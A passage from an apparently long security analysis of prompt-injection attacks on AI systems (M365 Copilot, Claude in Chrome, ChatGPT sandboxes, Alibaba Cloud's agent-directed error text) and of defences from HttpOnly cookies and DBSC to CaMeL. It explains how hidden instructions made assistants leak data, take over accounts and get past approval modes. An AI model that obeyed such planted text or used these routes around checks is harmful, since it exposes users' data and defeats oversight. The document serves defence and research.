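ChatGPT used the Gmail connection itself and passed on what it found, but the attacker didn't get the victim's password or OAuth token. A sandbox like this may contain other credentials, because programs often need a login to install software from a private store. Operators commonly keep such logins in environment variables, which any code in the sandbox can read. If the store accepts only internal connections, a stolen login may be useless from outside, but injected code can use it from inside the sandbox. The sandboxes also had broader permissions than they needed, since installing software requires reading from the store but not writing to it.

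OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the store. Check Point warns that other AI platforms may have the same design.

### A document that opened a two-way channel

In the HuggingChat and Rovo attacks, data travelled only one way, so the attacker had to decide in advance what to ask for. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026), from the research team at the data security company Rubrik, describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot without this limit.

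The victim asks Copilot a question about a malicious document. Hidden text in the document makes Copilot run the attacker's code in its sandbox. The code breaks out of the sandbox onto the host machine and opens a connection to the attacker. The attacker can then type prompts into the victim's Copilot and read the complete answers without the victim doing anything more. The flaw, CVE-2026-32193, has a severity score of 8.8.

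The attacker obtained the victim's Microsoft 365 data one prompt at a time through an assistant that was already signed in, so they didn't need to copy the victim's session token. They could reach only the passwords and codes contained in the victim's messages and documents.

A two-way channel makes those much easier to find, because an attacker who can see the answers can learn which services the victim uses and then search for messages from them. With a fixed instruction, the attacker has to guess the services, and a long list of guesses is more likely to make the model treat the instruction as suspicious.

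Lahav calls ChatMate the first publicly documented case of "remote prompt execution", but acknowledges that an earlier attack came close. In Reprompt, by the security firm Varonis, the attacker's server chose each new instruction based on Copilot's previous answer. Reprompt used internet access that Copilot was meant to have, whereas ChatMate had to break through an isolation barrier. This difference affects what Microsoft needs to repair, but matters little to users whose mail an attacker is reading.

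### Login codes and live sessions

An attacker who reads a mailbox has not yet taken over a session, though people often describe all of these attacks as session theft. For example, Varonis lists multi-factor authentication codes among the data that an attacker could take through SearchLeak, the Copilot flaw from June 2026 that began with a link instead of a file.

Such a code usually expires within minutes and is useless without the password. An attacker who already has the password, perhaps from an old data breach, can start a login to make the site email the victim a code, but the victim must then click the SearchLeak link before the code expires. This attack is awkward, and it doesn't work for codes from an app on the victim's phone. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although its severity score was only 6.5, which The Next Web attributes to the click it required.

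Some services let people log in with an emailed code or link alone, so an attacker who can read the mailbox can log in too. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* demonstrates this with Anthropic's browser extension, which lets Claude read and operate the user's web pages. In the attack, the user asks Claude to summarise recent emails, and hidden instructions in one of them make Claude run a script in the browser.

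The script could read the user's Gmail inbox because the browser attached the user's cookies, including those marked HttpOnly, to the script's requests. The script sent the messages to Zenity's server, and Claude then wrote the summary as usual.

Zenity then took over accounts at Slack, X and Claude.ai. In each case, the attack made the service email the victim a login code, login link or password-reset code, and the script collected it from the inbox. The service then issued the attacker a new, genuine session token, so there was no need to steal or forge the victim's. The victim might notice an unfamiliar device in the account's list of logins. The Claude.ai account was especially valuable because it gave access to the victim's old chats, uploaded files and connected services.

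In Google Drive, the script shared all the victim's files with the attacker's account, partly by using a Google cookie that scripts can read. Zenity points out that the attacker would keep access even if the victim followed the usual advice after a break-in and changed their password, logged out of every device and reset two-factor authentication. The victim would have to find and remove the sharing permissions.

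Claude in Chrome has a mode that asks before acting, but the attack got around it. The tool that runs scripts didn't need approval for each site. In the Drive attack, the injected text made Claude add Drive to the plan it showed the user. The plan looked like a sensible proposal to read emails and help with files. Users approved the sites Claude could visit but learned very little about what it would do there.

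Zenity reported the flaws in December 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic closed the first report as "informative" and said the second was ineligible for its disclosure programme. Zenity gives no success rate, and Anthropic has since replaced its models from that time. In Anthropic's September tests, no browser attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, so Zenity's email might well fail today.

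### The newest exits from Copilot

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published by the network security company Cato on 3 December, describes three more ways to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. All three attacks began with an email rather than an uploaded file, and the victim didn't have to open it. When the victim next asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material and followed the instructions hidden in it.

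Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains how the data left:

| What Copilot produced | What sent the data out | Flaw | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | The code sandbox, despite its network restrictions | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September |
| A Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link | Microsoft's background processing of the saved file | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November |
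| An image address | Microsoft's Bing service, which fetched the image | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November |

AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) gives the same three dates. Microsoft fixed the flaws on its own servers, so customers have nothing to install.

The most unusual of the three exits is a file. Copilot saves a document containing a link with confidential data in it, and Microsoft's software contacts the link's address while processing the document. The user doesn't have to open the file, and a CSP can't block the request because no browser makes it. A company that checks files only as they enter the assistant would miss one the assistant wrote.

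The Bing exit is more troubling because it suggests that repairs can lag well behind disclosure. In June, Varonis had publicly described SearchLeak, which also used Bing to pass data on. Cato reported the flaws it found between 29 July and 20 August, but a route through Bing stayed open until the middle of November, about three months after the last report. Microsoft had rated the sandbox flaw critical, with a score of 8.6, and closed that route much sooner.

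In 2025, the same research team had found EchoLeak, an earlier Copilot attack that began with an email. Cato says "too little progress has been made" since then. It sells protection for AI tools, so it has an interest in saying this, but its explanation is convincing. Copilot still couldn't reliably distinguish outside text from legitimate instructions, and it had gained abilities that were useful to customers but gave data more ways to leave, such as displaying images, writing files and running code.

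### Why lists of approved addresses fail

A list of approved addresses controls which servers an assistant can contact, but often not who can read the data once it gets there. Anthropic's API stores files for anyone with a key. OpenAI's package store kept text that any account's sandbox could read. In both cases, the data went only to a server that the operator trusted, and the attacker collected it from there.

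A service that forwards requests causes the same problem without storing anything. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46401 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+1* records that in SearchLeak the browser contacted only Bing, which Copilot's CSP allowed, and Bing's server then passed on the stolen text. The CSP could not block that second step because it restricts only the browser.

Short lists of permitted sites are still worth having. HuggingChat sent data to an unknown site, which even a basic list would have blocked. With a list in place, an attacker has to find a permitted service that can receive the stolen data. But many of the services that make an assistant useful accept data from the public, including cloud storage, code-hosting sites and online forms. An operator who removes them all will have an assistant that can't save or share much of its work.

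For a service that stores data, the rule has to cover the account and the action as well as the address. A sandbox could be allowed to use Anthropic's API only with the user's own key, or to read packages without writing to the store. This is harder to enforce than a list of addresses, because the key is normally inside an encrypted request. A filter that checks only the server's name can't distinguish the user's key from the attacker's, so the operator has to decrypt the traffic or supply the key outside the sandbox. Even that wouldn't have blocked the Bing route, because the attacker didn't need an account. Microsoft had to change what Bing would fetch or stop Copilot from sending it such addresses.

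## Have these attacks been used against real users?

Researchers usually test these attacks on themselves. Rehberger's DeepSeek script only showed a login token on the screen, and Parameter attacked ChatGPT accounts it had set up for the test. A demonstration like this proves that a flaw exists and shows what an attacker could gain from it, but doesn't prove that any criminal has used it. An attempted attack on real systems is stronger evidence of danger, even if it failed. To confirm a theft, an investigator has to identify a victim, what they lost and how the attacker took it.

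Several demonstrations show that a file uploaded to an AI tool can be used to steal session tokens, but there appear to be no publicly confirmed thefts from real users.

Even attempts are hard to find. The closest case is probably the AGENTS.md file that Forever Security found in a customer's Downloads folder, since somebody was trying to run malware on the customer's computer. But nobody uploaded that file to Codex, and the attack failed. ReLeak, the newest set of attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is not known to have been exploited.

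### Did anyone exploit the n8n and Open WebUI flaws?

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that it knows attackers have exploited. As of July, the catalogue did not include the n8n upload flaw, which let an attacker forge an administrator's session, according to *CVE-2026-21858 (GCVE-0-2026-21858)* (2026), a record kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. In a separate assessment on 8 January, the day after Cyera published the details, CISA recorded no exploitation.

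Later, from 27 January, Shadowserver saw attempts to exploit the flaw on its honeypots, decoy servers that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. It counted 53 connections on 20 July. The decoys have no real users, so these attempts stole nothing, and some of the connections may have come from companies looking for vulnerable servers.

CIRCL also includes an entry from KEVIntel, a service that tracks exploited flaws. On 7 February, KEVIntel listed the flaw as successfully exploited, with 70% confidence, based on a public report. The entry names no victim. EIP, a site that collects exploits, has 22 public ones for this flaw and notes that the security company VulnCheck also lists it as exploited. So attackers have almost certainly tried it, and some probably succeeded. But none of these entries describes what an attacker took, so it is unclear whether anyone has used the flaw to forge a session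 outside a test.

A second n8n flaw makes it harder to tell whether attackers have used the upload flaw. NVD's *CVE-2025-68613* records that this second flaw is in CISA's catalogue, and links to research by the internet company Akamai on Zerobot, malware that targets n8n. Rapid7 explains that an attacker needs a login to exploit the flaw, but that a public exploit combines it with the upload flaw to take over a server from outside. heise's *n8n*, a German news report on the attacks, mentions the same combination but notes that CISA gives no details of what the attackers did. They may have got in through the upload flaw, with a stolen password or with an account of their own.

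There is no sign that anyone has exploited Open WebUI's audio flaw, which let a sound file open as a web page. CISA's assessment of 19 May, reproduced by GCVE (2026), records only a proof of concept. In August, NVD's *CVE-2026-45315 Detail* still had no notice that the flaw was in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

| | n8n upload flaw | Second n8n flaw | Open WebUI audio flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
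| CVE number | CVE-2026-21858 | CVE-2025-68613 | CVE-2026-45315 |
| What the attacker needs | A form that strangers can reach | A login | A login and a victim who opens a link |
| In CISA's catalogue? | Not as of July 2026 | Yes | Not as of August 2026 |
| Other evidence | Attempts on decoys; two lists count it as exploited | Malware that targets n8n | A proof of concept |

The two records also include forecasts from EPSS, a statistical model that estimates the chance that somebody will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The estimate was 78% for the n8n upload flaw in early October and 0.006% for the Open WebUI flaw in late May, ten days after publication. Much of that gap is probably because attacks on n8n are easier to automate. A program can search the internet for n8n servers and attack each one without a login, whereas an attacker who targets Open WebUI needs an account on a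 particular server and a colleague who will click.

The same features make the Open WebUI attack hard to observe. A honeypot (a decoy server) has no logged-in staff to open a link, so it would probably never record the attack. The lack of reports is therefore evidence against mass attacks on Open WebUI, but much weaker evidence against a single attack inside one company.

### Hostile instructions on the public web

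Web pages are easier to survey than private documents. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) describes a search for injected instructions in Common Crawl, an archive that takes a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. The researchers searched for common phrases such as "if you are an AI", had Gemini judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and reviewed the results by hand. They needed the last two steps because most of the phrase matches were harmless, and many came from articles and papers about prompt injection.

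Google reports that the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give the counts, so the rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

The injections were mostly crude. Some were pranks to change an assistant's tone, and others were instructions to recommend the site's owner over competitors. One site tried to send AI systems to a page that streamed text forever, presumably to waste their resources. A few injections told the assistant to delete all the files on the user's machine, which the researchers thought unlikely to work. Only a small number were attempts to steal data, and the example the researchers published was a site owner's experiment. They saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025.

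The scan counted planted instructions, so it can't show whether any assistant read them, obeyed them or had anything worth stealing. It also leaves out most social media and misses unusually worded instructions. Most importantly, Common Crawl doesn't contain the files that people email to each other or upload to a chatbot, so the 32% rise is poor evidence either that poisoned documents are spreading or that they are rare.

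Security companies have found some more serious attempts on live websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that the security firm Forcepoint found instructions meant to commit financial fraud, destroy data and steal API keys. Stealing API keys is the closest of these to session theft, because an attacker can use a stolen key directly. Mayur Sewani, a researcher at Forcepoint, said the impact depends on the agent's privileges and that a browser AI "that can only summarize is low-risk". *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July the security firm Zscaler found sites with hidden text designed to make agents send cryptocurrency payments, which would let an attacker take money without stealing a token.

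Attackers also put malicious material in the public collections of skills that agents load. ESET, an antivirus maker, examined 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* reports that ESET found tens of thousands of suspicious skills and thousands that were clearly malicious. The clearly malicious ones would be about 1% or less of the total. As with web pages, the figures don't count the people who installed a malicious skill or lost anything to it.

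### Injection tools for sale

Some criminals now sell software that generates emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. In July 2026, the email security company Proofpoint reported that it had seen such tools on underground forums, and described them as "still experimental" but no longer hypothetical. Prices start at about $150 a month, according to *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026).

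The PDFs are the samples most relevant to uploaded files. Some contain white text on a white background, and some contain instructions for an AI agent to drop its current task and email spreadsheet files to the attacker. One calendar invitation contained instructions to upload information to the attacker and then delete the evidence. These samples are meant to steal documents and other information rather than login tokens, which is unsurprising because few assistants can access a browser's session token.

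An advertisement on a criminal forum shows that somebody expects buyers, but it doesn't prove that the product works. Tarre notes that how consistently agents will follow the hidden instructions is still uncertain, and that most attackers still rely on tricking people because it works. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, adds that Proofpoint had not established that these techniques were widely used. However, the product costs only $150 a month, so a buyer needs very few successes to make a profit, and no longer needs to know how to build a deceptive PDF.

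Criminals have at least tried injection against automated systems. Proofpoint cites a case from earlier in 2026 that appears to come from *Fooling AI Agents*, a report by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Scammers hid instructions in their page's HTML to persuade an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve the page. The instructions targeted the AI reviewer, and people who saw the advertisement would have been victims of an ordinary scam.

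### When a cloud provider did it

The clearest recent case of injected instructions reaching a real user's agent involves Alibaba Cloud. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer was using an AI agent to run ordinary queries through the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour, many of the queries began to fail, and some of the error responses contained a long block of English text telling the agent to send back information about the user and itself.

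The text contained requests for the computer's login name, the user's email address from Git, the public IP address and the location of the project's code. It also contained requests for the agent's name, model, current task, operating instructions and permitted tools. None of this was necessary for the queries. The list doesn't include passwords or session tokens, but an attacker who knew an agent's instructions and tools could write a much better injection for that agent.

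The developer checked whether somebody had tampered with the connection. A separate program received the same response over a connection with a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain, but only when the request carried the official tool's exact identifying text. This suggests the response came from the service itself, though the developer ran the checks on only one machine and another forum user couldn't reproduce the result.

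Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that the responses were its own. In a statement on 2 December, it said that frequent calls from an AI agent had triggered a measure against automated abuse, and that it would use the information only for security. It promised to use such measures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and said that "countermeasure information will no longer be returned as prompts". The statement does not explain why the developer got the text back from a single request. The earlier hour of heavy use may have marked the developer's account or machine, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

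The developer didn't supply the information, and there is no evidence that any agent did. Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether it received any. The attempt to collect data is confirmed, its source is admitted and a defensive motive is plausible, but no theft has been confirmed. The text arrived in the output of a trusted tool, which an agent has to read to do its job, rather than in an uploaded file.

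### Why the public record is misleading

Most public knowledge of these attacks comes from researchers who look for them. Yaniv Miron, a threat researcher at Proofpoint, told Tarre that the vast majority of reporting on prompt injection has come from research and speculation rather than real attacks. Researchers also rarely publish failed attacks, so someone who reads only their posts will overestimate how easily the attacks work. That reader will also learn almost nothing about how often criminals use them.

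The companies that run AI tools know much more than outsiders. If a malicious document made an assistant send data to an unknown server, the operator may have the document, the conversation and a log of the request, none of which outsiders have. Microsoft, for example, is far better placed than Cato to check whether anyone used ReLeak before the fixes. HotCRP checked its stored documents for signs of exploitation, which is a good model, but a commercial operator has less reason to publish the result if it finds a theft.

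A stolen token also leaves little trace of how the thief got it. The server receives a valid token, perhaps from an unfamiliar address, and there are no failed password attempts to investigate. A victim who notices a strange login will probably suspect phishing or malware, since both are familiar ways to lose an account. They are unlikely to connect it with a PDF they asked a chatbot to summarise two weeks earlier. Even if they do, the saved chat may contain no evidence, as in the Rovo attack.

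These gaps could easily hide a few targeted thefts but are less likely to hide a large campaign, because thousands of customers of the same tool would report stolen accounts and the operator would have a pattern to investigate.

Many of the firms that report the danger also sell protection against it. One Proofpoint post about criminals' use of indirect prompt injection ends by inviting readers to schedule a product demonstration. These firms choose which incidents to publish, and often only they have the evidence. Their findings can still be true, and Proofpoint was fairly careful to call the tools experimental. But such reports are more convincing when somebody else can check the central claim, as BleepingComputer did with Forever Security's download page.

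## Which defences break the chain, and what do they cost?

Operators can choose defences by taking an attack that worked, changing one thing, and seeing what the attacker can still do. They can't rely on incident counts, because public records don't show how often criminals attempt these attacks.

The table covers the text file that led DeepSeek to write a script into its answer and the sound file in Open WebUI that opened as a web page. The DeepSeek entries assume that the script also sends the token to the attacker, a step Rehberger left out of the demonstration.

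| Attack | Single change | Does the attacker get the token? | Can the attacker still act as the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek text file | Server checks that the file's name, label and bytes agree | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek text file | Model ignores the instruction | No | No |
| DeepSeek text file | Page encodes the answer | No | No |
| DeepSeek text file | CSP blocks inline scripts | No | No |
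| DeepSeek text file | CSP limits the addresses the page can contact | Perhaps, by another route | Yes, while the page is open |
| DeepSeek text file | HttpOnly cookie replaces localStorage | No | Yes, while the page is open |
| DeepSeek text file | Token expires after ten minutes | Yes | Yes, until it expires or the page closes |
| Open WebUI sound file | Server picks the extension from a list of audio types | No | No |
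| Open WebUI sound file | Server forces a download | No | No |
| Open WebUI sound file | Server adds only the nosniff header | Yes | Yes |
| Open WebUI sound file | HttpOnly cookie replaces localStorage | No | Yes, while the page is open |
| Open WebUI sound file | Token expires after ten minutes | Yes | Yes, until it expires or the page closes |

The defences that leave the attacker with nothing all stop the script from running. The model's refusal is the least dependable of these because it can fail on the next attempt. Limiting which addresses the script can contact is even weaker, since the script may be able to redirect the browser to the attacker's site with the token in the URL.

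### Does any one fix break the chain?

GitHub's *Open WebUI has stored XSS via attacker-controlled file extension* (2026), the advisory on the sound file, lists three fixes and says that "any one breaks the chain". Choosing a safe extension or forcing a download does break it, but using an HttpOnly cookie does so only if the chain is defined as ending when the attacker copies the token.

With the cookie in place, the script still runs and can request the victim's chats or change their settings. The attack on the business bank worked this way, without copying a token.

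The cookie fix also would not fully prevent theft. GitHub notes that Open WebUI keeps an OAuth token in another cookie without the HttpOnly flag. If only the localStorage token were moved, the script could still read the OAuth token.

Administrators are the most worrying case. According to the advisory, someone with an administrator's token could in theory run code on the server through the plugin feature, though the researchers didn't test this. A script in an administrator's open page could probably send the same request without having the token, and the attacker's code would then stay on the server after the page closed.

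HttpOnly is still worth having. *OAuth 2.0 for Browser-Based Applications* (Parecki, De Ryck and Waite), a best-practice document from the internet standards body IETF, ranks hijacking an open page as less severe than stealing tokens. The attacker can act only through the victim's browser, and other servers may refuse requests from that page. A site can reduce the damage further by asking for the password or a passkey before anyone creates an API key, changes an email address or installs a plugin.

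### Cookies, lifetimes and revocation

The cookie fix in the advisory includes a SameSite setting, which stops the browser from attaching the cookie to certain requests that start on another site. This protects against cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious site makes a visitor's browser send a request to a site where the visitor is logged in. The setting wouldn't have helped against either attack in the table, because both scripts ran inside the trusted site. Bingler and colleagues cite cross-site scripting as one reason not to rely on SameSite alone to prevent forged requests.

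A site that moves its token from localStorage to a cookie needs this protection more than before, because the browser now attaches the credential automatically. Under the strictest setting, someone who follows an emailed link to a private page can arrive without their cookie and get an error, even though they are logged in. Bingler and colleagues suggest using one cookie for reading and a stricter one for making changes.

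Short lifetimes make a stolen token less useful, but they help less if the attacker's script keeps running. Parecki and colleagues describe a script that copies the current token every ten seconds, so the attacker always has a fresh one.

Many services combine short-lived access tokens with refresh token rotation. Each refresh token works once, and if someone presents an old one, the server can cancel the session because reuse suggests that there are two copies. An attacker can avoid detection by taking the newest token and deleting the application's copy, so that only the attacker uses it.

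A script may not need the existing tokens. It can open a hidden frame and start a new login, which succeeds without a password if the user is still signed in at the login service and gives the attacker a separate set of tokens. DPoP, an extension that makes the client sign its requests with a private key, doesn't prevent this because the attacker can register their own key. Requiring a click for every login would prevent it but would also break single sign-on, and Parecki and colleagues consider it impractical.

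Their preferred design keeps the tokens on a server, known as a backend for frontend. The browser has only an HttpOnly session cookie and sends each request to this server, which adds the access token and passes the request on. A malicious script then has no tokens to steal and can't complete a new login, because that requires a credential only the server has. The script can still send requests from the open page.

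This design requires running another server, and all traffic has to go through it. If an outside company hosts the server, that company can see everything the user does. Parecki and colleagues still strongly recommend the design for business applications and any that handle personal data, which covers most AI chat tools.

Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires, and how well it works depends on where the site keeps its session records. If they are on the server, an operator can end a session at once by deleting its record. A self-contained token is harder to cancel, though with a backend for frontend, revoking the OAuth tokens behind the cookie is enough. Somebody has to notice the theft first, and revocation doesn't undo what the attacker has already done, such as sharing files with another account.

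### Sessions tied to one device

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) make a copied cookie useless within minutes. When the user logs in, the browser creates a pair of keys. It gives the public key to the site and keeps the private key in the computer's security hardware, where nobody can export it. The site then issues a short-lived cookie. When the cookie expires, the browser holds back the next request until it gets a new one. To get it, the browser must use the private key to sign a challenge from the server, which a thief on another machine can't do.

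*Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) reports a "significant reduction" in session theft at Google since an early version launched, but gives no figure.

DBSC mainly targets malware that copies cookies from a computer, and it does much less against the two attacks in the table. It protects only cookies, so a token in localStorage gets no benefit until the developer moves it to a cookie. If that cookie is HttpOnly, a script can't copy the token even without DBSC. The script can still use the live session, because the browser renews the cookie as it would for any other request. W3C's draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), lists stopping an attacker who is active on the user's device as a non-goal.

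DBSC also wouldn't have stopped the n8n attack if the server accepted sessions without a registered key, as DBSC allows for older browsers, because the attacker could have forged such a session. It is more useful in a case like the AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the attacker tried to run a program that might have copied the browser's cookies.

Support for DBSC has spread quickly in 2026. Chrome 146 made it publicly available on Windows in April. In May, Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced that it was on by default for Workspace customers using Chrome on Windows, and available to people with personal accounts. In August, TechSpot's *Chrome's new security feature could make stolen session cookies virtually useless* (2026) still described a rollout limited to some users on Windows and macOS. Zorz (2026), in *Vercel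 ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews*, reports that the web hosting company Vercel began rolling out DBSC in November.

The best public figures come from Report URI, a website monitoring service that has offered DBSC at every login since 1 September. *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* (Helme, 2026) reports that 67.7% of active sessions were bound to a device. Its users are mostly security professionals and developers, so the share may differ on other sites.

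Balliauw (2026), in *Device Bound Session Credentials in ASP.NET Core*, says that in mid-September only Chrome supported the feature, and only with an experimental flag turned on. That is hard to accept as a general description, because Helme's figure would then mean that two-thirds of Report URI's sessions came from people who had changed a hidden setting. Balliauw also describes the server code in Microsoft's .NET 11 as experimental, so .NET developers may want to wait.

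Report URI needed just under four months to get Device Bound Session Credentials from the first code to every login. Helme describes the problems in *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials*. The server logged out real users because it mistook a request sent during a cookie renewal for a theft. In another bug, two requests that arrived together erased the record of the key, and the session became an ordinary one with no sign of a problem in the logs. Logins through a company's single sign-on often failed to bind at all.

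Some gaps are deliberate. Firefox users get ordinary cookies so that they aren't locked out. Chrome can also skip the process if the security hardware is busy or the renewal address is unreachable. According to Google's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, it then falls back to a long-lived cookie if the site has set one. A site that accepts that cookie alone still has the weakness that DBSC was meant to remove.

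Google is considering keys stored in software for devices without suitable hardware. Helme decided against software keys because the hardware guarantee is the reason for using DBSC. A software key would probably be better than none, provided the site doesn't trust it as much as a hardware key.

### Keeping secrets out of an agent's reach

An agent can leak an API key only if it can read the key. With a secret broker, the agent works in a sandbox that holds no real credentials and sends its requests to a separate program outside. That program checks each request, adds the key and sends it on. If an injected instruction makes the agent print every environment variable, the output contains no real credentials.

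Anthropic described such a system for the web version of Claude Code in October 2025. The sandbox has a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. When the agent sends code to GitHub, the proxy checks the content and destination, for example that the code is going to the permitted branch, and only then attaches the user's GitHub token.

Like an HttpOnly cookie, a broker hides the secret but doesn't stop an attacker from using it. If the broker adds an email credential to any request, an injected agent can still send email, so the broker needs rules about what each credential may be used for. Parecki and colleagues advise that backends for frontends should list the permitted servers, match each type of request to a fixed destination, and restrict the permitted methods. Brokers need the same restrictions, because otherwise an attacker might get the broker to send the key to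 their own server.

A broker could also have stopped the attacks that uploaded files to Anthropic's API with the attacker's own key. If it had always replaced the key in the request with the user's, the stolen file would have gone to the user's account, where the attacker couldn't read it.

The broker's drawbacks are mostly in engineering. It has to decrypt traffic to change it, every service needs its own rules, and programs that read a key from an environment variable may stop working. The broker also holds all the secrets, which makes it an attractive target.

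Tokens with narrow permissions limit the damage if the rules fail. A coding agent, for example, can have a token for one project instead of a whole account. This works less well for a mailbox. Gmail has a permission that covers only message headers, but an assistant that summarises emails needs their text, which includes any login codes. Accounts that send login codes by email are safer with a login method that doesn't rely on email.

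Limits on outgoing traffic need the same precision, covering the account and the action as well as the address. An assistant that reads the web is harder to restrict. One option is to let it open only addresses already in a search index, which won't include an address containing a user's password. This blocks new and private pages, and small amounts of data can still leak. An attacker could publish one page for each letter and learn a short code from the order in which the assistant opens them.

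Some vendors offer these limits as a restricted mode. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT in February 2026, mainly for people at high risk of attack. It restricts browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network, and it turns off or limits several other features. These restrictions make the assistant much less useful for research. Administrators should also test what such a mode blocks, since turning off web search in Atlassian's Rovo left its page-opening tool working.

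### Plans that a file can't change

Other designs let the agent keep its tools but prevent untrusted text from controlling how it uses them. The best-known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the minutes in notes.txt to everyone who attended. CaMeL gives this request to a privileged model, which is never given the file. The model writes a short program that opens the file, finds the attendees' addresses and sends the minutes to them. To find the addresses, the program uses a quarantined model, which reads the file but has no tools. If notes.txt also contains an instruction to open a password file, the instruction isn't carried out, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model can't add one.

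The file could still supply a false address. CaMeL therefore runs the program in an interpreter that records where each value came from and who may see it. Before every action, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. A policy might let the interpreter send the minutes to people who already have access to them, but require it to ask the user before sending them to anyone else.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these guarantees, while an undefended system completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task, which makes it slower and more expensive.

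The tasks it can no longer complete are often ones where the next step depends on the file's contents. If a user asks the assistant to do everything on the to-do list in an email, the privileged model can't write the program without reading the list. A coding agent that follows a project's setup instructions has the same problem. People want agents for many tasks like these, so the loss in practice could be greater than seven percentage points. Someone also has to write the policies, and a user who gets too many approval requests may approve them all.

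Later designs try to recover some of this flexibility. Microsoft's FIDES lets the planning model work one step at a time, labels each piece of data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and blocks sensitive actions once untrusted text has influenced the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a design for agents that operate a screen, in which the planner writes out all the steps in advance, with alternatives for what it might encounter. This design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, but an attacker can still change what appears on the screen so that the agent takes a harmful branch already in the plan.

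None of this would have stopped the DeepSeek attack. CaMeL controls which tools an agent uses and what data reaches them, but DeepSeek's model used no tools. It returned text to the person who had asked for it, which CaMeL permits, and the chat page turned that text into a script. A quarantined model could write the same markup into a summary, so the page has to encode the answer whichever design produced it. The Open WebUI sound file is even further outside CaMeL's scope, because the script ran without any model choosing an action.

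### Asking a person first

A person who has to approve actions can catch one that no rule covers, such as a payment to a strange account. But approval came too late in Notion's assistant, and in Claude in Chrome the user approved a plan that didn't show the script.

The approval message should therefore come from the software that carries out the action and show the real recipient and data. The model's own description is less reliable because the injected text may have influenced it too.

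Asking people to approve actions mainly takes up their attention. Anthropic reported in 2025 that running Claude Code in a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use. When limits make most actions harmless, fewer need approval, and people are more likely to read the prompts that remain. Approval does nothing against a script in a chat answer, since the page runs it without a permission prompt.

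### Checking the type of a file

File-type validation compares a file's name, declared type and bytes, and rejects the file if they disagree. This would have caught the Open WebUI sound file, but not DeepSeek's file, which really was plain text.

These checks add little overhead, but they take some care. Plain text has no signature to compare, and a Word document has the same signature as an ordinary ZIP archive, so the server has to inspect the archive's contents to tell them apart.

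*Countermind* (Schwarz, 2025) proposes a much larger system that includes this check. A sandbox first compares a document's signature with its declared type and extension. It then extracts all the text, including comments, metadata and words inside images, and removes any macros and scripts. Other components examine the text for hidden instructions and restrict which subjects the model can draw on when it answers.

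Schwarz writes that tests of Countermind "have not yet been conducted". Schwarz expects indirect injection to succeed 10% of the time with Countermind, compared with 60% with standard safeguards, and estimates that each text reply would take 450 milliseconds instead of 300, or 650 with the image sandbox.

Testing would probably expose problems in Schwarz's design. It requires a cryptographic code proving that text came from a genuine client and wasn't altered on the way. In an indirect attack, the victim uploads the malicious file through the genuine client, so the code would be valid. The strict character filter would also miss lookalike letters, which Schwarz expects it to reject, because the client encodes the user's text in ordinary characters before the filter checks it. The plan for documents includes the signature check, but the plan for audio, where Open WebUI needed it, does not.

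Restricting the model's subjects also requires access to its internal activity, which a company that rents a commercial model doesn't have. The document sandbox is the most practical part, and a developer could build it without the rest.

### What to do first

For a chat front end, the most urgent work is to keep scripts from running:

1. Encode or sanitise every answer when the browser displays it, and clean converted documents in the same way. This covers typed prompts, files and database records, because they all pass through the same code.
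2. Choose the content type of uploaded files on the server, and force a download for anything outside a short list. Cleaning the model's answers does nothing about a file that opens by itself.
3. Add a CSP that blocks inline scripts. It can catch a mistake in the first two steps, but policies often have gaps, so it shouldn't replace them.
4. Move login tokens to HttpOnly, SameSite cookies, and ask for the password or a passkey again before sensitive changes. This limits what a script can do if everything above fails.
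5. Shorten token lifetimes, make revocation easy and then add DBSC. These mostly help after a theft, and DBSC takes the most work.

Model training, injection detectors and extraction fixes such as Prism matter less than these defences for protecting a session, but more for preventing a false summary.

An agent needs a different order, because it can do harm without running a script in anyone's browser:

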